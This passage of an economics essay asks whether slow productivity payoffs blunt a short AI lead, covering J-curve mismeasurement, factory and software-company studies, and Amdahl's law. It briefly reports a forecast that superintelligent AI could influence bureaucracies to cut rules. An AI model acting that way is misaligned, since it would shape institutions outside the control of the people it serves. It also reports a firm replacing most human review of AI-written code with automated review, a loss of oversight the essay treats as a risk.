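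| | Early year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in true output | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Growth in measured output | about 0% | 2.5% |
| Contribution of intangible capital | 0 points | 0.5 points |
| True TFP growth | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Measured TFP growth | about 0% | 2.5% |

The official figures would show stagnation followed by a boom, although true TFP growth was the same in both years.

The example also shows that a long slump in the figures requires either enormous uncounted investment or some other cause. When the other inputs are constant, the early error lasts only as long as the share of output going into intangibles keeps rising. For measured growth to stay at zero for ten years while true output grew by 2 percent a year, companies would have to end up putting about 18 percent of their output into uncounted intangibles.

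### Estimating the invisible

Nobody can look up φI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. Investors pay for everything that helps a company earn money, whether or not it appears on the balance sheet. If companies with an extra $1 of some asset are typically worth an extra $2, the other dollar may be the value of intangibles that come with the asset. For example, a company that buys computers and trains specialists to use them should be worth more than its computers would cost to replace.

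They tested this on listed American companies from 1962 to 2017, with more than 260,000 yearly observations. For each extra dollar of ordinary assets, a company's market value was about one dollar higher, as expected if investors price those assets correctly. For each extra dollar of accumulated research and development, it was about $2 to $3 higher, or somewhat less after allowing for spending on sales and administration. Each dollar of research therefore seems to come with roughly a dollar or more of other intangibles.

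The J-curve paper had no comparable company data on computers, so it relied on earlier work. Hitt, Yang and Brynjolfsson (2002), in *Intangible Assets*, found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Brynjolfsson and Yang, in *The Intangible Benefits and Costs of Investments*, put the figure at up to $10, using data on more than 1,000 companies. The J-curve paper uses a multiplier of 10 for both hardware and software, which implies $9 of intangibles for every dollar of computer capital.

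To correct the official figures, they also assume that the stock of intangibles grows as fast as measured capital. The formula then becomes much simpler:

g(B) = (1 − η)g(A) + η[g(I) − g(K)].

Suppose that a tenth of true output goes into intangibles, measured TFP grows by 1 percent, intangible investment by 8 percent and capital by 3 percent. True TFP growth is then 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 percent. If intangible investment grew by only 3 percent, like capital, true TFP growth would be 0.9 percent. Official figures therefore understate growth only when hidden intangible investment is growing quickly, however large it is.

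This explains why the correction for research and development is small even though American companies do so much of it. Research spending has been fairly steady for decades, so the two errors nearly cancel out, and by the end of 2017 the corrected level of TFP was only 1.6 percent below the official one. The correction for computer hardware raised TFP by 3.2 percent at the end of 2016. Software investment had grown much faster, and correcting for it raised TFP by about 12.4 percent. With all the corrections, TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017.

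These results depend heavily on the multiplier. A multiplier of 5 implies $4 of intangibles per dollar of computer capital instead of $9. If the correction shrinks in proportion, it would fall from 15.9 percent to about 7 percent. It would be about 3.5 percent with a multiplier of 3, and a little under 2 percent with a multiplier of 2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also show results for these smaller multipliers, and find that the software correction remains noticeable and keeps growing.

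There are good reasons to take the smaller values seriously. A standard error of $4 means that the estimate of $12 is compatible with anything from about $4 to $20. Investors can also misjudge what companies are worth. And a company with many computers may have a high market value for reasons largely unrelated to reorganizing around them, such as a strong brand or weak competition. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they are describing a correlation between market value and assets, not showing that one causes the other. But the correction is right only if the extra market value reflects intangibles that companies built alongside their computers. Large uncounted investments probably exist, since the case studies describe them in detail, but the figure of 15.9 percent is only a rough estimate.

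### Why the J-curve does not explain the slowdown

The model seems well suited to explaining the weak figures after 2004, because companies might have been busy building intangibles that nobody counted. The estimates point the other way:

| Average TFP growth per year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| Corrected for intangibles | 2.20% | 0.71% | 1.49 points |

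The correction raises growth in both periods, but more in the earlier one, so it makes the slowdown larger. As Syverson points out, mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if it worsened at about the time the slowdown began. For software, the error was largest at the end of the 1990s, when official figures understated TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points a year. It was near zero in 2010 and had risen only to 0.30 points by the end of 2016.

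The calculation assumes that the multiplier never changed. If each dollar of software came with more intangibles after 2004 than before, more of the recent growth would be hidden. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but don't have the data on computers to test it, and without such evidence the slowdown looks real.

The same estimates cast doubt on the J-curve as an explanation of Solow's original remark. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present his paradox as one example of the general pattern, but they calculate that the gap between official and corrected TFP became most noticeable in the 1990s, several years after Solow wrote, and that the J-curve for software began in that decade. The understatement was greatest when official productivity growth was already strong. So the accounting error probably made growth in the 1990s look weaker than it was, and explains little of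 the poor performance of the 1970s and 1980s. The small share of computers in total capital and the slow pace of reorganization remain better explanations for those years.

They also applied the idea to AI. American GDP grew about 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2017 than from 2000 to 2007, which amounted to $107 billion of missing output in 2017. Measured corporate investment in AI that year was between $26 billion and $39 billion. Each dollar of it would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of uncounted intangibles to account for all the missing output. They consider this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies invested far less in AI. The calculation works backward from the missing output to the intangibles that would be needed, so it cannot show that companies built them.

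### Mismeasurement and real delay

Syverson separates the J-curve from the claim that new technologies take a long time to pay off, though people often cite it as evidence for that claim. He and his coauthors had argued in earlier work that the benefits of a new technology arrive late because companies must first develop and install what it needs. He describes the J-curve as a "(mis-)measurement phenomenon" that can occur along the way, and it concerns whether statisticians record production when it happens.

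Suppose a bakery's staff spend a fifth of their hours testing recipes and learning to use a new oven, and the bakery sells fewer loaves. Measured productivity falls. The J-curve correction adds the value of the recipes and training to the bakery's output, and true productivity may not have fallen at all. But the bakery still has fewer loaves to sell, and if the recipes take three years to improve the baking, customers wait three years regardless of how output is measured.

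Suppose a second bakery uses its new oven to make better bread and serve people faster, at the same price and in the same quantity. Its customers benefit from the first day, but its measured productivity doesn't change either, because statisticians often miss improvements in quality and speed. A third bakery might have bought an oven that doesn't work. All three could report equally disappointing figures, but only the first has the kind of delay that the argument from slow payoffs depends on.

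Inaccurate productivity figures can suggest a delay that isn't there, and even accurate figures can hide a long one. Research and development shows almost no J-curve today, although a project started this year may take a decade to produce anything useful. The results of older projects arrive in the meantime and keep the totals smooth.

Weak productivity growth is therefore poor evidence on its own for judging a lead of a few months in AI. Companies may still be reorganizing, they may already be benefiting in ways nobody measures, or the technology may be disappointing. The figures are even less informative about military power. National accounts value most government services at what they cost to provide, so if an intelligence agency became twice as good at breaking into foreign networks on the same budget, its recorded output would hardly change.

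Better evidence of delay comes from following individual organizations from when they get a technology until they get the result they wanted. The studies of companies' computers come closer to this than any national statistic. They support a delay of several years before the largest gains, but they also found a normal return within the first year, before most of the reorganization had happened.

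## Is AI showing the same delay?

The best evidence on what happens to an organization after it adopts AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links surveys of manufacturers' AI use, conducted with the US Census Bureau, to official records of output, staff and equipment. One sample covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other has about 55,000 companies that reported their AI use for 2017, with performance figures from 2012 to 2021.

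The surveys asked about machine vision, AI-enabled robots, and software for jobs such as scheduling production, maintaining equipment and forecasting sales. About 23 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, and managers most often named cost as the obstacle. The study shows how factories adjust to AI, but because its surveys predate ChatGPT, it can't show how quickly a chatbot or a coding agent raises productivity.

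### An early loss

Well-run companies may be more likely to adopt AI and also more productive for other reasons, so McElheran and colleagues estimated AI's effect on productivity in several ways. The simplest compares plants that are alike in size, industry, management, equipment and other software. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ) had TFP about 1.3 percent lower. The researchers also followed the same companies from 2012, when hardly any used AI, to 2017, and found a TFP loss of about 2 percent.

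The study also uses an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much AI a plant uses but should not affect its productivity in any other way. The variable is whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers did not name it used 0.083 standard deviations more AI than otherwise similar plants and produced about 6 percent less per worker. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, so it multiplies the gap by about twelve (1 ÷ 0.083) to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation more AI use. For TFP, the estimate is a 44 percent loss.

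Multiplying by twelve also magnifies any mistake. A manager who names missing expertise has at least thought about AI, and may run a better plant in ways the controls miss. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make one-off products and in single-plant companies, where having the expertise did not lead to more AI use. In those plants, productivity hardly differed with expertise either, which supports their method. But even if the 44 percent is right, it applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the expertise. These plants were much less digitized than average and probably had worse data. The estimates of 1 to 2 percent are a better guide to the typical adopter, although errors in measuring AI use probably make them too small.

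### A real cost

A loss like this could exist only on paper, because of the accounting error that the J-curve model describes. Lower profits would not show that the loss was real, since companies deduct spending on intangible capital. But according to the instrumental-variable estimates, AI also caused changes that are easier to see, leading plants to hold more half-finished goods, use more industrial robots and employ fewer workers.

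The half-finished goods are the most direct sign of lost production. Many American factories keep such stocks low so that problems show up quickly, and an increase suggests that work was no longer moving smoothly from one step to the next. The robots and job cuts show that plants were reorganizing, but neither proves that the plants lost output.

Plants at least 25 years old had the largest TFP loss, 68 percent by the instrumental-variable estimate, while younger plants show no clear loss. Older plants that adopted AI dropped management practices that had worked well, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures and know the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that dropping these practices explains roughly half of the older plants' loss. At MacroMed, the medical manufacturer described earlier, workers held back new machines by keeping old habits. The older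 plants in this study seem to have made the opposite mistake and discarded habits they still needed.

Measuring plants individually may overstate the productivity loss for a whole company. Plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher labor productivity when other plants in the same company used it. This estimate also comes from the instrumental-variable method and deserves the same caution as the large estimated losses.

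### A later gain, mostly for young companies

Companies that used more AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster over those four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent more in sales and 0.3 percent more in labor productivity. These comparisons leave out companies that failed, so they probably overstate AI's benefits.

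The averages hide large differences by age. Putting three ages into the study's equations gives these effects of one standard deviation more AI use:

| Age of company | Effect on productivity, 2012–2017 | Effect on labor productivity growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | about 0 |

The exact values are uncertain because they come from a line fitted through all the companies, but companies younger than about 13 years show no early loss, and the 50-year-old company shows no recovery by 2021. If most of the delay comes from dismantling old routines, a new organization built around AI could avoid much of it.

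### How fast current AI is spreading

Language models spread far more quickly than industrial AI did. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. Someone who asks one question a week counts as a user, so the figure is weak evidence of how much people use the models for work.

Figures for businesses are lower but also rising fast. Statistics Canada found that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2 percent a year later and 19.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Agyekum reports in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). Electric motors took about ten years to spread by a similar amount in American factories. The comparison favors AI, because a business counts as an adopter even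 if it uses AI for a single small job.

In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large customers. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. They measured the model's output in tokens, which are small pieces of text. Total output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among customers that had joined by June 2025, so their increased use accounted for about half of the total growth.

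Employees used AI mainly for writing, communication, and finding and combining information. Early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. This resembles the way offices first used personal computers. Among American public companies, adopters were larger and spent more on research and administration, so they may already have had more of the intangible capital that AI requires. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that organizations are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

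*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve Board staff, finds that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most American firms use it lightly or not at all.

### Quick gains for workers, unclear gains for companies

Individual workers can benefit from AI almost immediately. Agyekum reviews experiments and workplace studies that found large gains in writing, consulting and customer support, especially for less experienced workers. However, AI made results worse on some tasks beyond its abilities. A study of Danish administrative records also found that adopting chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours.

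These findings are compatible, because saving time on a task does not automatically raise a company's output. If a lawyer drafts a contract in half the time but then waits a week for the client's approval, the firm finishes no more contracts. It gains only if the lawyer takes on other work or the firm reorganizes to need fewer lawyers. According to Agyekum, most economists accept that AI helps where people use it, and they mainly disagree about how much of that gain reaches companies and the wider economy. Forecasts of the TFP gain range from well under 1 percent in total over a decade to more than a percentage point a year. If the low forecasts are right, weak national figures are not a sign of delay, because no large gain is coming.

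There is less evidence on whole companies, and much of it concerns older kinds of AI. One study in Agyekum's review found that investing in AI made companies grow faster, mainly by helping them create new products, and that the gains were concentrated in larger companies. Another found that German companies using AI were more productive. McElheran and colleagues found less favorable results, which they think is partly because their sample includes many smaller companies.

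Executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026). This is weak evidence, because these executives have to justify their AI spending.

### The national figures

Labor productivity at American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official release cited in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at a 3.7 percent rate while hours worked grew by only 0.1 percent.

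One quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to the trend. Government statisticians raised their estimate for the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and Quartz (2026) reported that they had cut the first quarter's from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports 2.1 percent growth over the year to the third quarter.

That is faster than productivity growth from 2007 to 2019, which averaged only 1.5 percent a year, but no faster than the average of 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. The improvement therefore began about three years before ChatGPT.

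TFP has been weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (March 2026) reports that in 2025 output rose by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labor by 1.1 percent. By the bakery formula, inputs grew by about 1.6 percent. Using more exact weights, the Bureau reports input growth of 1.7 percent and TFP growth of 0.8 percent, down from 1.5 percent in 2024.

The November 2026 release breaks down the 2025 figures by industry. TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. That looks more like Harberger's "mushrooms", where growth is concentrated in some industries, than the broad, "yeast-like" growth of the 1920s, although data for a single year are much noisier than data for a decade.

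### Why these figures cannot isolate AI

Labor productivity rises when companies give workers more equipment, whether or not it involves AI. Investment in software grew 11.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, faster than investment in any other type of asset, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software investment as a rough sign of AI adoption, but the period began well before language models were in common use, and most software is not AI.

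TFP can grow slowly even when a technology is useful. As with computers, AI software leaves TFP unchanged if it raises output only by about as much as expected from its cost. The J-curve may also be holding down measured TFP.

Companies can also raise productivity by working their existing staff and equipment harder. A restaurant that fills more tables with the same number of waiters has higher output per hour, but it has not learned to do anything better, and the gain disappears when business slows. *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Federal Reserve research attributes much of the recent improvement to investment and this heavier use of equipment and labor.

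Weak hiring has a similar effect on the figures. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics points out in Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026) that hours have grown slowly while output stayed strong, which raises output per hour. Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo adds there that productivity might be even higher if more people were moving to jobs that suit them better. Some employers may be hiring less because AI now does part of the work, but national totals of output and hours would look the same whether or not that was the reason. Carollo and colleagues find some effects on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but only small and mixed effects on employment overall.

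### Economists who see an effect, and those who don't

An early effect would most plausibly appear in the information sector, which includes software, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centers. In the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), Oksana Leukhina and Gus Gerlach calculate that the sector's output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent for the whole economy. They think AI may be the cause.

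The sector's productivity has grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year since 2010, so only about 6 points of the latest rise are above trend. The sector has 1.8 percent of American employment, and its average worker produced about four times as much as the average American worker in early 2024, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. The above-trend growth would therefore add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth (0.07 × 6), which is substantial for such a small sector.

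But the growth may come from making AI instead of using it, as Robert Gordon argued about computers in the 1990s. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output, so their fast-growing sales could raise the sector's figures even if their customers gained nothing. The gains were also uneven in 2025, when labor productivity rose 12.9 percent at software publishers but fell 10.8 percent at wired telecommunications companies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

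Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has had only a small effect on productivity across the whole economy so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity mostly reflects earlier causes. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute accepts their finding. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI Revolution*, also expects the gains to come. On present evidence, Carollo and colleagues have the better case about the national figures, but the figures for the information sector are the best reason to think that this is starting to change.

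### How long is the delay?

The factory study gives the clearest evidence on how long the delay lasts, but it cannot date the turning point because it does not record the year each company adopted AI. A typical 25-year-old company had lost about 2 percent of its productivity by 2017 and regained about 0.3 percentage points by 2021. The two figures measure productivity slightly differently, but they suggest that the average adopter was still behind four to nine years after adopting AI. That is slower than computers, which roughly covered their cost within a year. Young companies, however, show a gain from the start.

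National productivity data cover only four years since the launch of ChatGPT. Either the economy-wide payoff from language models takes longer than that, or it has begun and is still too small to distinguish. An effect of a few tenths of a percentage point could easily go undetected in figures that statisticians revise by half a point or more. The data don't show when the delay will end, so they don't support a forecast of ten years or of forty.

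Counting from 2022 may also be misleading, because much of the four-year record concerns tools considerably weaker than those on sale now. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, the industry TFP figures stop at 2025, and each generation of models has been able to complete longer software tasks than the last. The national figures don't show whether companies needed those years to reorganize or were mostly waiting for AI they could rely on. Better models may also take years to raise productivity if companies have to reorganize first, but a much better model could raise it soon after arriving if reliability was the main obstacle.

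## Can AI shorten the delay by doing the reorganization itself?

People had to redesign factories around electric motors and retrain clerks to use early computers, which took years. AI may be different because it can already do some of the redesigning, programming and teaching that a new technology requires. If it can supply most of its own complementary investment, motors and computers are a poor guide to how long the delay will last. The second premise of the argument from slow payoffs, that complementary investment takes years, would then be false.

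### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner gives the best-known version of this objection. He expects AI to become a "drop-in remote worker," an agent that a company could take on much like a new remote employee. The chatbots of 2024 answered short questions and had almost no information about the company using them. A drop-in worker would read the company's documents, use its ordinary software, consult colleagues and spend days or weeks on a project. Aschenbrenner thinks fitting weaker models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, and a drop-in worker would need far less of it. Companies might therefore get little out of the weaker models, then gain a great deal suddenly once drop-in workers arrive.

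Companies already know how to hire, instruct and supervise remote staff, so they would have less to invent than the factory owners of 1900 did. Customers can also use a new model over the internet on the day of its release. And AI can do part of the adapting by moving records out of an old system, writing the software that connects the old system to a new one, and answering employees' questions while they learn. Old software is one of the main things that hold companies back, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

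However, a worker who fits into an existing job leaves the organization as it was. The large gains from motors came after factories removed the shafts, and a drop-in worker in an unchanged office resembles the big motor in the basement at Taftville. This could still be worth a lot, since thousands of cheap workers are more valuable than a lower coal bill. But someone has to decide what these workers should do and check their work, and an office designed for fifty employees has few people to do that.

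New companies could avoid this problem by organizing themselves around AI from the start. As earlier sections described, new cotton mills chose electricity sooner than old ones, and young manufacturers showed no early loss from AI. But a new company still needs customers, money and often a license. Established companies produce most of an economy's output, and even a much better competitor usually needs years to take their business.

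### Do new technologies spread faster than old ones?

In "An Exploration of Technology Diffusion" (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread through 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. AI therefore won't necessarily take the forty years that factories needed for the motor.

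But an adoption lag in this sense ends when a country starts to use a technology, which may be long before the technology pays off. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, while falling further behind in how intensively they use them.

Generative AI shows the same gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss a survey which found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They add that personal computers may have spread faster, measured by hours of use, and that a computer cost far more to try. Use of generative AI has grown a lot since 2024, so these percentages are out of date.

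### How much remote work can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the drop-in worker. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for pay, in fields including architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the professional did. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

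In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent acceptably, according to Anthropic, while two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, completed about 21 percent. Forecasts that treat the ability of 2025 models as the limit on adoption are therefore out of date.

The projects leave out much of what reorganizing a business involves. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that requires dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded back-end programming (the parts of a program that users don't see), because evaluators could not easily inspect it on the testing platform. Excluding back-end programming may make AI look worse than it is, since programming is one of its strengths, but the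 other exclusions probably make it look better than it is.

Freelance projects are also unusually easy to hand over, because someone has already defined the job, written the instructions and gathered the files. A hospital that wants to change how it admits patients has no such brief. Much of the necessary information is in the heads of its nurses and clerks, who also have to agree to the change, and it may take months to see whether the new system works better.

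A success rate of 41.3 percent also creates work for people. A manager who gives an agent ten projects can expect about four good results, but someone has to check all ten to find them. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, the company saves little. The success rate will probably keep rising, but the need for checking falls more slowly than the failure rate, because even if an agent fails only one project in twenty, nobody knows in advance which one.

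### Why the slowest step matters most

Engineers who design computers use a formula, called Amdahl's law, for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Suppose the whole job originally takes one unit of time. AI can speed up a share s of it, and does that share m times faster. The rest still takes 1 − s, and the faster part now takes s/m, so

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/m).

If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it gets done about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 percent instantly, the remaining 20 percent would take as long as before, so the job would get done at most five times faster.

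The same arithmetic applies to a reorganization. Suppose that adopting AI throughout an industry would take ten years at the old pace:

| Share of the work AI can speed up | Time needed if AI does that share ten times faster | Time needed if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2 years |
| 95% | about 1.5 years | 6 months |

Better AI makes little difference in the first two rows. The share of the work that AI can do at all matters far more. To finish a ten-year reorganization within a six-month lead, AI would have to do 95 percent of the work instantly.

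The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the slow part stays the same size, but neither has to be true. A company may be able to run some steps at the same time or drop a slow one. However, speeding up one step can lengthen another, because people then have more output to check.

### A company that doubled its output of code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and found both effects. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it becomes part of the main code.

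He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, along with logs of who used AI tools and when. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Comparing AI users with other developers would have been misleading, because early users were already much more productive.

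The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. Some of this increase occurred among all developers, whether or not they used AI. The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods give average gains from adoption of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, although He and colleagues argue that these methods understate gains that grow over time.

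Code review became the bottleneck. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. After the target was announced, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval than similar ones without the label.

The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI as well. The share of pull requests reviewed by an automated tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89 to 68 percent. People also reviewed less carefully, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Human review slowed the work, but the company still reached its target because it stopped insisting on human review.

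In this small case, AI did supply its own complement. It is less clear whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But that measure does not account for faults that nobody has found yet, or code that future developers will struggle to understand. A company that sells customer-support software can take this risk more easily than one that makes flight controls.

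The gain also varied with the age of the code. In codebases started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by about 44 percent. In older ones the gain was about 12 percent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer code also used more modern programming languages and tools, so age may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, the pattern resembles the difference between new and old factories.

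Conditions at this company were unusually favorable. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and the monthly cost of its main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues think other companies should treat the result as an upper bound. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews less encouraging evidence. In one dataset of more than 10,000 developers, merged pull requests rose by 98 percent, but review time rose by 91 percent and the developers' organizations delivered software no better than before.

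Even in the favorable case, where the work happened entirely on screens, doubling one measure of output took ten months. That is much faster than the five to seven years companies needed to get the most from computers, but longer than a six-month lead. Better models may have helped, since several appeared during those ten months and the researchers could not separate their effect from that of growing experience. A company starting now with better AI might therefore need less time.

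### Bottlenecks outside the company

A software company can decide for itself to review less code, but many other organizations need somebody else's permission to drop their slowest step. This is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply. They distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products, each of which happens at its own speed. They argue that a laboratory can make a sudden advance in methods while the economic effects still take decades.

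In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan attributes the delay to the time it takes for products to become reliable, for users to learn them, and for organizations, laws and norms to change. Self-driving cars show why reliability can take so long. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Cars also improved by practicing and collecting data, but developers could expand the practice only as fast as safety allowed, and the process took more than two decades.

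Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains why better models may not help much. Earlier technologies have already sped up many of the easy steps in a workflow, so AI often speeds up a step that isn't causing the delay. In the formula, s may therefore be small. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, however good the AI is. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

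The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a rapid rise to superintelligence, rejects this picture in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It mainly argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious. A hospital may spend years approving a specialized program for detecting sepsis, while its doctors simply open ChatGPT. The Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Because AI resembles a human assistant, people can use it without waiting for their institution to change.

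Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures lump together very different uses. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys probably asked different questions, and both are old. Each side of the larger dispute is right about a different kind of activity. An aggressive adopter sets the pace where it can act alone or take customers from slower rivals, but not where a regulator, an insurer or a patient has to agree.

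The critics also doubt that learning from experience must be slow. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so two decades of work on self-driving cars may mostly show how inefficiently past AI learned from data. *Lab vs. Life* describes a related argument, that AI which becomes extremely good at programming may acquire general skills that carry over to fields where it gets little feedback. If so, people would not have to deploy each advance widely before the next one could come. If either argument is right, building a reliable product could take considerably less time. The arguments apply less to the time needed to change a law or persuade an insurer, which doesn't depend on how quickly AI learns.

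The AI Futures Project responds that it expects AI companies to adopt their own systems first and reach superintelligence, which could then influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. This assumes that AI research can speed up that much, which a later section examines. The group also says that adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces matters most, and it accepts that industry has more barriers, especially where companies must build robots and refit factories.

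By November 2026 the normal-technology camp had changed its emphasis. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think people and organizations will set the pace of change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. If a drug takes four years to discover and six to test, instant discovery still leaves a six-year wait. To shorten that wait, Kapoor and colleagues ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could work faster.

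This concession matters for the argument from slow payoffs because a delay that comes from rules lasts only as long as people keep the rules. A government that believed its survival depended on AI might suspend many of them in weeks. We can't infer how long institutions would take to change in an emergency from how long they usually take.

### Which delays can AI remove?

AI could plausibly remove most of the delay that comes from a shortage of skilled computer work. Companies wait years for programmers to replace old systems, specialists to clean up data and somebody to write training materials. The rapid rise in the Remote Labor Index and the code company's ten months suggest that such work could shrink from years to months. Banks, insurers, media companies and software makers should benefit first because they do most of their work on computers.

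AI will probably help less with deciding how to reorganize. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended tasks, and redesigning a company is very open-ended. In an afternoon, AI can propose a hundred new ways to run a warehouse, but managers must try some of them and wait to see whether costs fall, customers complain or good employees leave. Simulation can rule out bad plans beforehand. It works best where somebody has already measured how the business operates, but at the manufacturer MacroMed the obstacle was a habit that nobody had thought to write down.

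Some delays depend on consent. AI can draft a license application or a new contract overnight, but a regulator still has to approve the application, and somebody has to accept responsibility if the system causes harm. However good AI becomes, these delays could last indefinitely unless governments change the rules, which could end them quickly.

Physical delays would be the hardest to remove. AI can improve designs and schedules, but concrete still has to set, data centers need power lines, and the suppliers of factory robots and their parts need time to expand. Suppose construction, approvals and waiting for results make up a fifth of a ten-year reorganization. Unless someone finds a way to shorten these steps or do them in parallel, the reorganization will take at least two years even if AI does everything else instantly, which is four times as long as a six-month lead.

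## How much is a few months' lead worth while adoption is slow?

The argument from slow payoffs rests on the contrast between a lead of months and a rollout of years. A simple calculation roughly illustrates what such a lead is worth, but it is not a forecast, because adoption in real countries does not follow a smooth curve.

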